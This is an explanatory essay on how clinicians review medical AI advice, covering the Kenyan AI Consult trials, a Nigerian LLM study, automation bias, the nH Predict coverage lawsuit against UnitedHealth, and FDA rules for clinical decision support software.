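*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues analysed 52 health care studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics summarises a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies more bluntly, reporting that the teams did no better than the AI alone. It also notes that people, especially highly trained experts, often distrust and override algorithms even after being told that the algorithm is more accurate.

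Yet most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* report benefits for human-AI teams. These findings are compatible because studies can compare the team with either the doctor alone or the software alone. Suppose a doctor alone is right for about 70% of patients, the software for about 90%, and the doctor with the software for about 85%. The team is 15 points better than the doctor and 5 points worse than the software. The 15-point gain should matter to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the software, while the 5-point loss should matter to one deciding whether to require a doctor's approval, since in this example the requirement would mean 50 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 patients. This is Meehl's argument again, and the pooled results don't refute it for tasks on which the software is clearly better.

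The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and models made different kinds of errors. The study used only written cases and did not test the usual arrangement, in which a single clinician decides whether to accept a model's answer. Different errors are useful only if the clinician's own answer can still influence the result, and the mammogram readers often adopted the AI's suggestion instead.

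*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of language models and found that clinicians using them did not always outperform the models alone. The models improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Studies of real care therefore need to measure the quality of decisions separately from the quality of notes.

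### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers a language model that commented on a visit when they asked it to. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct. In January 2025 Penda introduced a redesigned version that checks the record in the background whenever an officer finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription.

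The system, AI Consult, responds with one of three colours. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell is an alert that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a potentially serious problem, and the officer must read and acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

The boundary between yellow and red alerts is a decision threshold like those discussed earlier, but Penda set it with written instructions and examples in the model's prompt rather than a number. In early tests, the model issued too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, which risked teaching officers to ignore them. Penda made the rule for histories more lenient, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one alert made the system check a section the officer was still writing and issue another alert.

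*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the AI Consult tool and some without, at 15 clinics. Independent physicians judged the care from the written records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

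Employees of Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, carried out this study. It was a quality-improvement project, and its main results depend on what clinicians wrote down. A randomized trial soon followed, with researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute, the University of Birmingham and elsewhere.

### What the randomized trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of family physicians classified these events without knowing whether the officer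 had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, but the adjusted estimate favoured AI Consult, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The reversal probably arose because the trial randomized officers rather than patients, so the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. In an invented example, treatment failures are common at clinic A and rare at clinic B. At A, treatment fails for 30 of 1,000 AI patients (3%) and 16 of 400 control patients (4%). At B, it fails for 2 of 200 (1%) and 12 of 800 (1.5%). AI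 patients do better at both clinics, but their overall failure rate is 2.7%, compared with 2.3% for the control group, because most of them went to A. In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the overall result was not statistically significant.

### What the trial could detect

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs roughly

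n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. This must be multiplied by 1.5, the trial's allowance for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the total is about 7,000 patients. The trial aimed for 9,000, which also left room for patients lost to follow-up.

Expecting the tool to halve treatment failures was probably unrealistic, even if it improved care as much as the 2025 study suggested. That study's estimate of one treatment error avoided for every 13.9 visits equals about 7.2 per 100 visits. Since that was a 13% reduction, around 55 of every 100 visits without the tool must have contained a treatment error. Yet only 2 of every 100 control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused all of those failures, fewer than 4% of errors would lead to one. Avoiding 7.2 typical errors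 would then prevent about 0.26 failures per 100 patients, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 130,000 patients.

This estimate would be too low if AI Consult mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do. But the estimate shows how a tool could prevent many errors without a visible effect on the trial's main outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that go away by themselves, so better reasoning may change their outcomes very little.

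Other features of the trial made a benefit harder to see. It excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care. Two weeks is too short to see most of the harm from untreated high blood pressure or diabetes. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which may have left less for the tool to improve. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although its reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool.

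### Better notes and better decisions

Panel physicians also reviewed 2,000 records from the Kenyan trial. They were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate, and the note comprehensive, when the officer had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. Measures closer to what officers did changed less. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the care of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

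Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study that could distinguish good notes from good decisions. One of the five authors works at the World Bank, which helped fund the research. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised them after receiving comments from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. The blinded ratings cover 491 of the 660 visits, because a software error initially caused physicians to always see the unassisted plan first.

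The health workers revised their diagnoses in 41% of cases, their test orders in 33% and their prescriptions in 54%. Physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and after revision that share fell by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, while the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

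Academic physicians who saw only the records found more improvement than the on-site physicians did. In 59 cases selected because the on-site physicians had reported large harms or large changes, the academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 points lower for the revised plans. The on-site physicians' ratings of the same cases improved by less than 4 points, which again could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have learned something from the patients that made aggressive treatment less promising.

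Physicians' opinions are an imperfect standard, so the researchers also used laboratory tests. After seeing the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The on-site physicians also missed most of the urinary infections and anemia, so a plan made with the model's advice could match a physician's and still be wrong.

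These results help explain why human review failed to filter the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. The health workers followed about a third, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. If a model makes 30 good and 30 bad suggestions and the reviewer accepts 10 of each, she has rejected two-thirds of the good advice along with two-thirds of the bad.

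This was not apparent from the health workers' own reports. They said the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and reported an error by the model in 0.5% of cases. In the 2025 Kenyan study, every clinician with AI Consult who answered the survey said it had improved their care. Favourable surveys are poor evidence that patients benefit, though they may predict that clinicians will keep using a tool.

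In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, officers more often went wrong by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, at least for the 1,000 red alerts that the panel examined. The panel judged 918 of the model's alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these involved rejecting some or all of the advice, since officers followed it fully in only 195 cases.

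The two studies may differ because the red alerts covered only the problems the model rated most serious. The Kenyan panel also judged the advice from records, and the Nigerian study shows that such judgments can be more favourable than those of a doctor who has examined the patient. The panel rated only 42 of the 1,000 alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, so any estimate of how often officers caught bad alerts would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Better models may since have reduced the number of bad alerts, but that would not show how many of the remaining ones a hospital's clinicians catch.

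### Losing and gaining skill

Clinicians who check AI every day may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres that used AI assistance. Medical Economics cites their study as evidence that exposure to AI erodes skill. Agweyu and colleagues cite it more cautiously, to support the possibility that sustained reliance on AI could erode skill.

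The caution is justified because the study was observational. If doctors perform worse without AI after their hospital introduces it, the cause may be the software, or it may be a change in patients, workloads or which procedures are done without AI. Even if AI is the cause, the doctors may have kept their skills but begun to look less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

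The 2025 study of AI Consult found tentative evidence of the opposite effect. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first output was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool could flag them. Clinicians may also have learned which wording prevents an alert, and Penda was still adjusting the tool early in the study. Testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off would help distinguish these explanations.

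If clinicians lost skill over time, their review would become less effective. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 of 100 patients. If the share of these errors that a clinician corrects falls from 50% to 30%, she corrects three instead of five. A hospital that measured her performance when it introduced the software would not notice the decline unless it measured again.

### Which safeguards have evidence

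The simplest proposed safeguard is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the software's advice. The record is useful if someone later has to explain the decision. But the Nigerian health workers did this and still barely distinguished good advice from bad. No group in that study saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether committing to a plan helped a little. The analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked on the case in sequence. This supports keeping the clinician's own assessment in the process, but does not establish that clinicians should complete it first.

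Selective alerts have more support, though mostly as a way to get clinicians to pay attention. Penda's experience suggests that clinicians don't use tools they have to consult on their own initiative, and ignore tools that interrupt too often. The 2025 study found fewer errors with the three-colour system, and the system's effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Neither Kenyan study compared alert thresholds, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from limiting the alerts.

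Tang and Chen cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. This is a serious problem for deferral, because handing a case back to a doctor may itself make the doctor less accurate. A green tick might have a similar effect by suggesting that a record needs no further thought. The Kenyan panel audited 1,000 red alerts, so it could not have found errors in records that had received a green tick.

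A newer idea is to tell clinicians how much to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial of this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, one group first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and then a colour-coded confidence signal with each recommendation. Half the cases contain planted errors. The approach can only work if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but Tang and Chen's literature review finds that medical models' stated confidence carries little information about whether they are right.

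Protecting time for checking is sensible because automation bias increases when answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But none of the trials described here randomly gave some clinicians more time than others. Time may be necessary for good review, but it was not enough in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training and an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, longer than the median consultation of 11 minutes in the Kenyan trial.

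Auditing overrides has proved useful for finding problems. The panel's review showed that most of the officers' rejections of red alerts were unjustified, which Penda could not have learned from the rejection rate alone. The trial did not test whether telling officers about such mistakes would improve their later decisions, but the argument about human learning in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* gives some reason to expect that it would.

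An audit limited to overrides would miss the errors that Qazi and Dratsch planted, because those errors cause harm when the clinician agrees with the software. A hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of cases in which the clinician accepted the advice and, as with the sepsis scores, cases without an alert. For at least some of these, the reviewer should examine the patient or see test results that the original clinician did not have. Otherwise the reviewer may approve a plan that is well written but treats the wrong disease.

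## The nH Predict lawsuit and rules that a clinician must decide coverage

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group alleges that its staff, unlike the clinicians in those studies, were not free to reject software's advice, and that patients lost nursing care as a result. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. These plans pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled care every day, so someone has to decide when that need has ended. The parties dispute the extent to which a program called nH Predict made that decision.

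### What the program projects

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program similarly, but adds that it estimates how much function the patient will regain, the risk of a return to hospital and where similar patients went next.

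A forecast of how long patients stay is different from a judgment of how long they need to stay. Suppose five similar patients stayed 10, 13, 17, 24 and 41 days. A forecast of 17 days, the median, misses by the fewest days on average, and a forecast of 21 days, the mean, has the smallest average squared error. Either is a good prediction for planning, but an insurer that stopped paying on either day would cut short two of the five stays.

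The length of past stays also depends partly on when insurers stopped paying. If coverage ends on the projected date, many patients will leave then, and their records will make the projection look accurate. The same risk arose with the cancer model whose predictions helped cause the deaths it predicted.

### The case so far

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, although his physical therapist's notes still described paralysed and weak muscles. He stayed in the facility until he died about a year later, and paid about $150,000. Dale Tetzloff, who was recovering from a stroke, lost his coverage after 20 days. An appeal extended it to 40 days, but his doctor had recommended 100.

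In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), the two families accused UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals". More patients joined the lawsuit in April 2024, and the amended complaint made seven claims under state law.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the lawsuit's claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Federal Medicare standards govern which services a plan must cover and how it must decide coverage, and they displace state law on the same subject. A court therefore could not decide under state law whether using nH Predict was reasonable. The two surviving claims rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

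The surviving claims are about who made the coverage decisions, rather than whether those decisions were medically right. Accurate projections would not by themselves defeat the claims. If clinicians really made the denials, the patients could lose even if many of the denials were mistaken.

Tunheim also had to decide whether the patients had sued too early. Medicare has four levels of appeal, and none of the patients had completed all four. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case reached a court. Tunheim assumed this was true for the purposes of the motion, and let the case proceed because finishing the appeals would have been futile.

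| Issue | Patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's reply | Court's position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Only physicians deny coverage, and they do not rely on nH Predict | Undecided |
| Staff who depart from the projection | Managers discipline or dismiss them | Denies this | Undecided, but the company must produce records |
| Patients who win appeals | They soon receive another denial | Denies this | Assumed true only to decide whether the case could proceed |
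| 90% of appealed denials reversed | UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate | The figure appears to cover the whole market | Undecided |

The replies about staff, appeals and the 90% figure come from UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ruled on which documents the company must hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires documents on how nH Predict works, its design goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board and of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to produce the source code, rules or underlying data, because Elkins was not persuaded that they mattered to a claim about a broken promise. She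 left the question of whether nH Predict decided coverage for later in the case.

No court had certified a class by early October, so the case still formally concerned only the named patients. Their lawyers argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because of the unlawful use of nH Predict. On 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence against this theory. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

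### Measuring staff against the projection

According to Healthcare Finance News, a STAT investigation cited in the lawsuit found that UnitedHealth had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. An article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

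For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could meet it only by ending coverage on the projected day. A coordinator would have more freedom if it applied to the average of her cases. If she had 100 patients projected to stay 17 days each, their stays could total 17 days more than the projected 1,700. One patient who needed 17 extra days would use up that allowance, and she could then extend another patient's stay only if someone else left before their projected day.

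UnitedHealth describes a process that relies more on clinicians' judgment. It says about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. When they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information. Humana, which patients have sued over the same program, also says its process keeps a "human in the loop", according to HealthPayerIntelligence.

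A projection can affect the outcome even if no physician ever looks at it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, though it adds that they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. Suppose physicians end coverage in one of every five cases they receive, and each review is independent. A patient then has an 80% chance of keeping her coverage if her case goes to a physician once, but about a 51% chance (0.8³) if it goes three times. A coordinator whose job evaluation depends on the projected date has a reason to refer the case around then, even if she would otherwise have approved more care.

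This probably makes the records on coordinators' pay, evaluation and discipline more useful than the source code would have been. Elkins ordered the company to produce those records back to November 2017, and they could show whether managers rewarded agreement with the program. Comparing referral dates with projected dates would also help. If referrals clustered around the projected date much more than patients' recovery could explain, the program was influencing decisions, regardless of who signed them.

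The patients also rely on a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The rise fits their account but does not isolate the program's effect, because UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, at the same time as it handed naviHealth much of the work of managing this care. UnitedHealth also states that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which provide post-acute care too.

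### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that many reports attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, leaving the other 9,980 unreviewed.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every reversal corrects a wrongful denial and every failed appeal confirms a correct one, the wrongful share of all denials, w, must satisfy

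a × r ≤ w ≤ a × r + (1 − a).

With the complaint's figures, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every denial that wasn't appealed was right, to 99.98%, if every one of them was wrong.

Other data suggest an appeal rate above 0.2%. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The last row uses the study's main figures as given in Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

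| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% to 97.6% |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

The last row is strong evidence of a problem, because at least one in six denials was wrong unless insurers reversed many correct ones. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials of this kind that its members appealed. But the study covers admissions, whereas Lokken's dispute was over when to end a stay. UnitedHealth also states that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. The figures are therefore better evidence about insurers' denials than about the program.

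Reversals are an imperfect measure of error. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate could overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. The frailest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new records or because paying is cheaper than arguing. If UnitedHealth paid claims to keep them out of court, as the patients allege, its reversals are weaker evidence that the original denials were wrong.

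A random sample of denials that nobody appealed would narrow the range far more than additional appeals data. Independent clinicians could review the records as they stood on the day of denial, without knowing the projection or the insurer's decision. If they found 30% of 400 such denials wrongful, the true share would probably lie between about 25% and 35%. To learn whether nH Predict caused the wrongful denials, they would also need to review denials that staff made without it. A fair test would include stays that the insurer approved, since paying for care that a patient does not need is also an error.

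### Why insurers want such tools

Insurers have good reasons to predict lengths of stay. A facility that knows a patient will probably go home in two weeks can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time. Two coordinators may judge similar patients very differently, and a shared projection gives them the same starting point. Meehl's evidence suggests that such a projection may also be more accurate than either coordinator.

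Speed also matters, because a patient may be waiting in hospital for a coverage decision. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in approving insurance requests, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. The American Medical Association praised using AI to speed up prior authorization, but wanted a person to examine the patient's records before any denial.

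UnitedHealth also argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. It quotes a 2023 statement by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, that tools for managing the use of care can "reduce inappropriate utilization". Every insurer has to refuse some requests, and refusing care that a patient does not need is legitimate.

These arguments support using a projection to plan care, approve requests quickly and identify stays that deserve a closer look. They offer much less support for a 1% target. If some patients need longer stays than similar patients usually do, a good process should produce stays that differ from the projection. A manager who penalises those differences discards what the coordinator learned by examining the patient.

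### What the rules require of a reviewer

Under the main federal rule, 42 CFR 422.101, a Medicare Advantage plan must consider the "enrollee's medical history", physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when it decides whether care is medically necessary. A related section requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review any denial made on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The current wording began to apply in January 2024, after UnitedHealth had ended Lokken's coverage.

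CMS explained the rule to insurers in February 2024 with an example very close to this case. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. The process UnitedHealth describes would meet this standard if physicians follow it, but the process the patients allege would not.

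California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses the software more directly. A health plan's program may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset", and it may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. A projection from six million patients is group data, so a reviewer in California may consider it but also needs evidence about the individual.

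Other states have passed similar laws, and Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes growing pressure on plans to show that AI complements human judgment in these reviews. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment before a denial and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This requirement comes closest to addressing the problem of staff targets, because a physician who has to match a projection is not exercising independent judgment.

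But state laws may not help patients like Lokken. Tunheim held that the Medicare Act displaced three state insurance statutes that required reasonable, individual evaluation of claims. By the same reasoning, SB 1120 and the Arizona law probably cannot govern how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage, although they can protect people with other kinds of insurance. The federal rule requires much of what the patients wanted, but it also blocked most of their claims, leaving them mainly with Medicare's appeals process and a promise in the plan documents.

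Requiring a clinician to decide also achieves little if the clinician has no time to read the patient's record. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients in a separate lawsuit allege that a system at Cigna, another insurer, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. A doctor signing denials at that speed could not consider anyone's medical history. A regulator could detect this by checking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they depart from the software's recommendation and whether their written reasons mention facts specific to the patient.

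CMS faces similar questions about its own WISeR pilot, which has used AI since January 2026 to help review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare in six states. CMS says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that denial rates are inappropriately high, and in March it sued CMS for records of the pilot's design, safeguards and performance.

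## Human review in US and EU medical AI law

Medicare's coverage rules govern insurers and specify who must approve a denial, while other rules govern the makers of clinical software. In the United States, a product can avoid federal device review if clinicians can check the grounds for its recommendations. In the European Union, similar software usually has to pass an outside assessment even if clinicians can check those grounds, and makers will also have to design it so that people can oversee it. Britain plans to rewrite its rules after a national commission spent a year on the subject, including who should be held responsible for the software's mistakes.

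### Four criteria for avoiding device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Before selling a moderately risky device, the maker usually has to show FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

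1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

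FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The first two concern inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Similarly, a program may use a radiologist's written report of a scan but not the scan itself. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their families directly or is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment.

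The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal requirement of interpretability. FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. The maker should also list the inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including which patients the data came from and how well the algorithm performed. Each time the software makes a recommendation, it should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data. FDA's guidance applies however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

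The criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to enable. It does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the recommendations or catch the bad ones. FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The 29 January version made one minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

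The biggest change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that named one diagnosis or treatment, or gave a risk score for a specific disease, failed the third criterion. FDA still says a specific output or directive fails, but it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. FDA's examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and another that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) lists this change among its key takeaways.

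FDA could resume enforcement against such software without any action by Congress, because the policy does not exempt it by law. The policy also has a weakness, because someone, in practice usually the maker, has to determine that only one option is appropriate before the clinician sees the recommendation. If the maker is wrong, the clinician sees only one answer, when a list might have reminded her of the alternative.

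The second change concerns urgency and automation bias. In 2022, FDA considered both under the third criterion, when deciding whether software merely supported a professional's judgment. It now considers them under the fourth. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that removing them from the third criterion lets professionals use software in more ways without it becoming a device. But software has to meet all four criteria, so both factors can still count against it. FDA still holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis.

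Whether FDA enforces device requirements can depend on the forecast period alone. FDA will not enforce them for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Software that analyses patient records to detect sepsis and alert staff is also a device, and the Epic scores fit that description.

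FDA also loosened its advice on what clinicians should see. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail suited to the user, which could include the logic. It advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. This is sensible for a busy clinic, but it lets the maker choose what appears on the first screen, and a clinician may never open the other screens.

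Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) seems right that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. FDA relaxed its treatment of single recommendations but kept the condition that a clinician must be able to check them.

### Two products, one on each side

FDA's examples of how the test works include a program that suggests treatments for patients with end-stage kidney disease and another that suggests what to do after an annual mammogram.

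| Criterion | Kidney treatment list | Mammogram follow-up list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: uses the diagnosis, test results and demographics in the record | Met: uses the mammogram report, not the image |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met: offers a list of options | Met: offers a list of options |
| 4. Basis open to independent review | Met: names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them and flags missing data | Not met: does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that mattered most |
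| Result | Not a device | Device |

Neither decision is urgent, and the FDA assumes that the clinicians have enough time and training for both. The mammogram program also comes with substantial evidence. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports its performance measured against cancers found later. But a doctor cannot tell how those cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, so she cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients.

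If the maker disclosed the missing facts, the mammogram program might qualify for the exemption even if its recommendations stayed the same. The test therefore depends on what the maker discloses, whereas device review would examine whether the product works. FDA has not found that the mammogram program is less accurate than the kidney program. The kidney program could be based on a poor guideline, and FDA will not have checked, though a clinician who knows the guideline well may notice.

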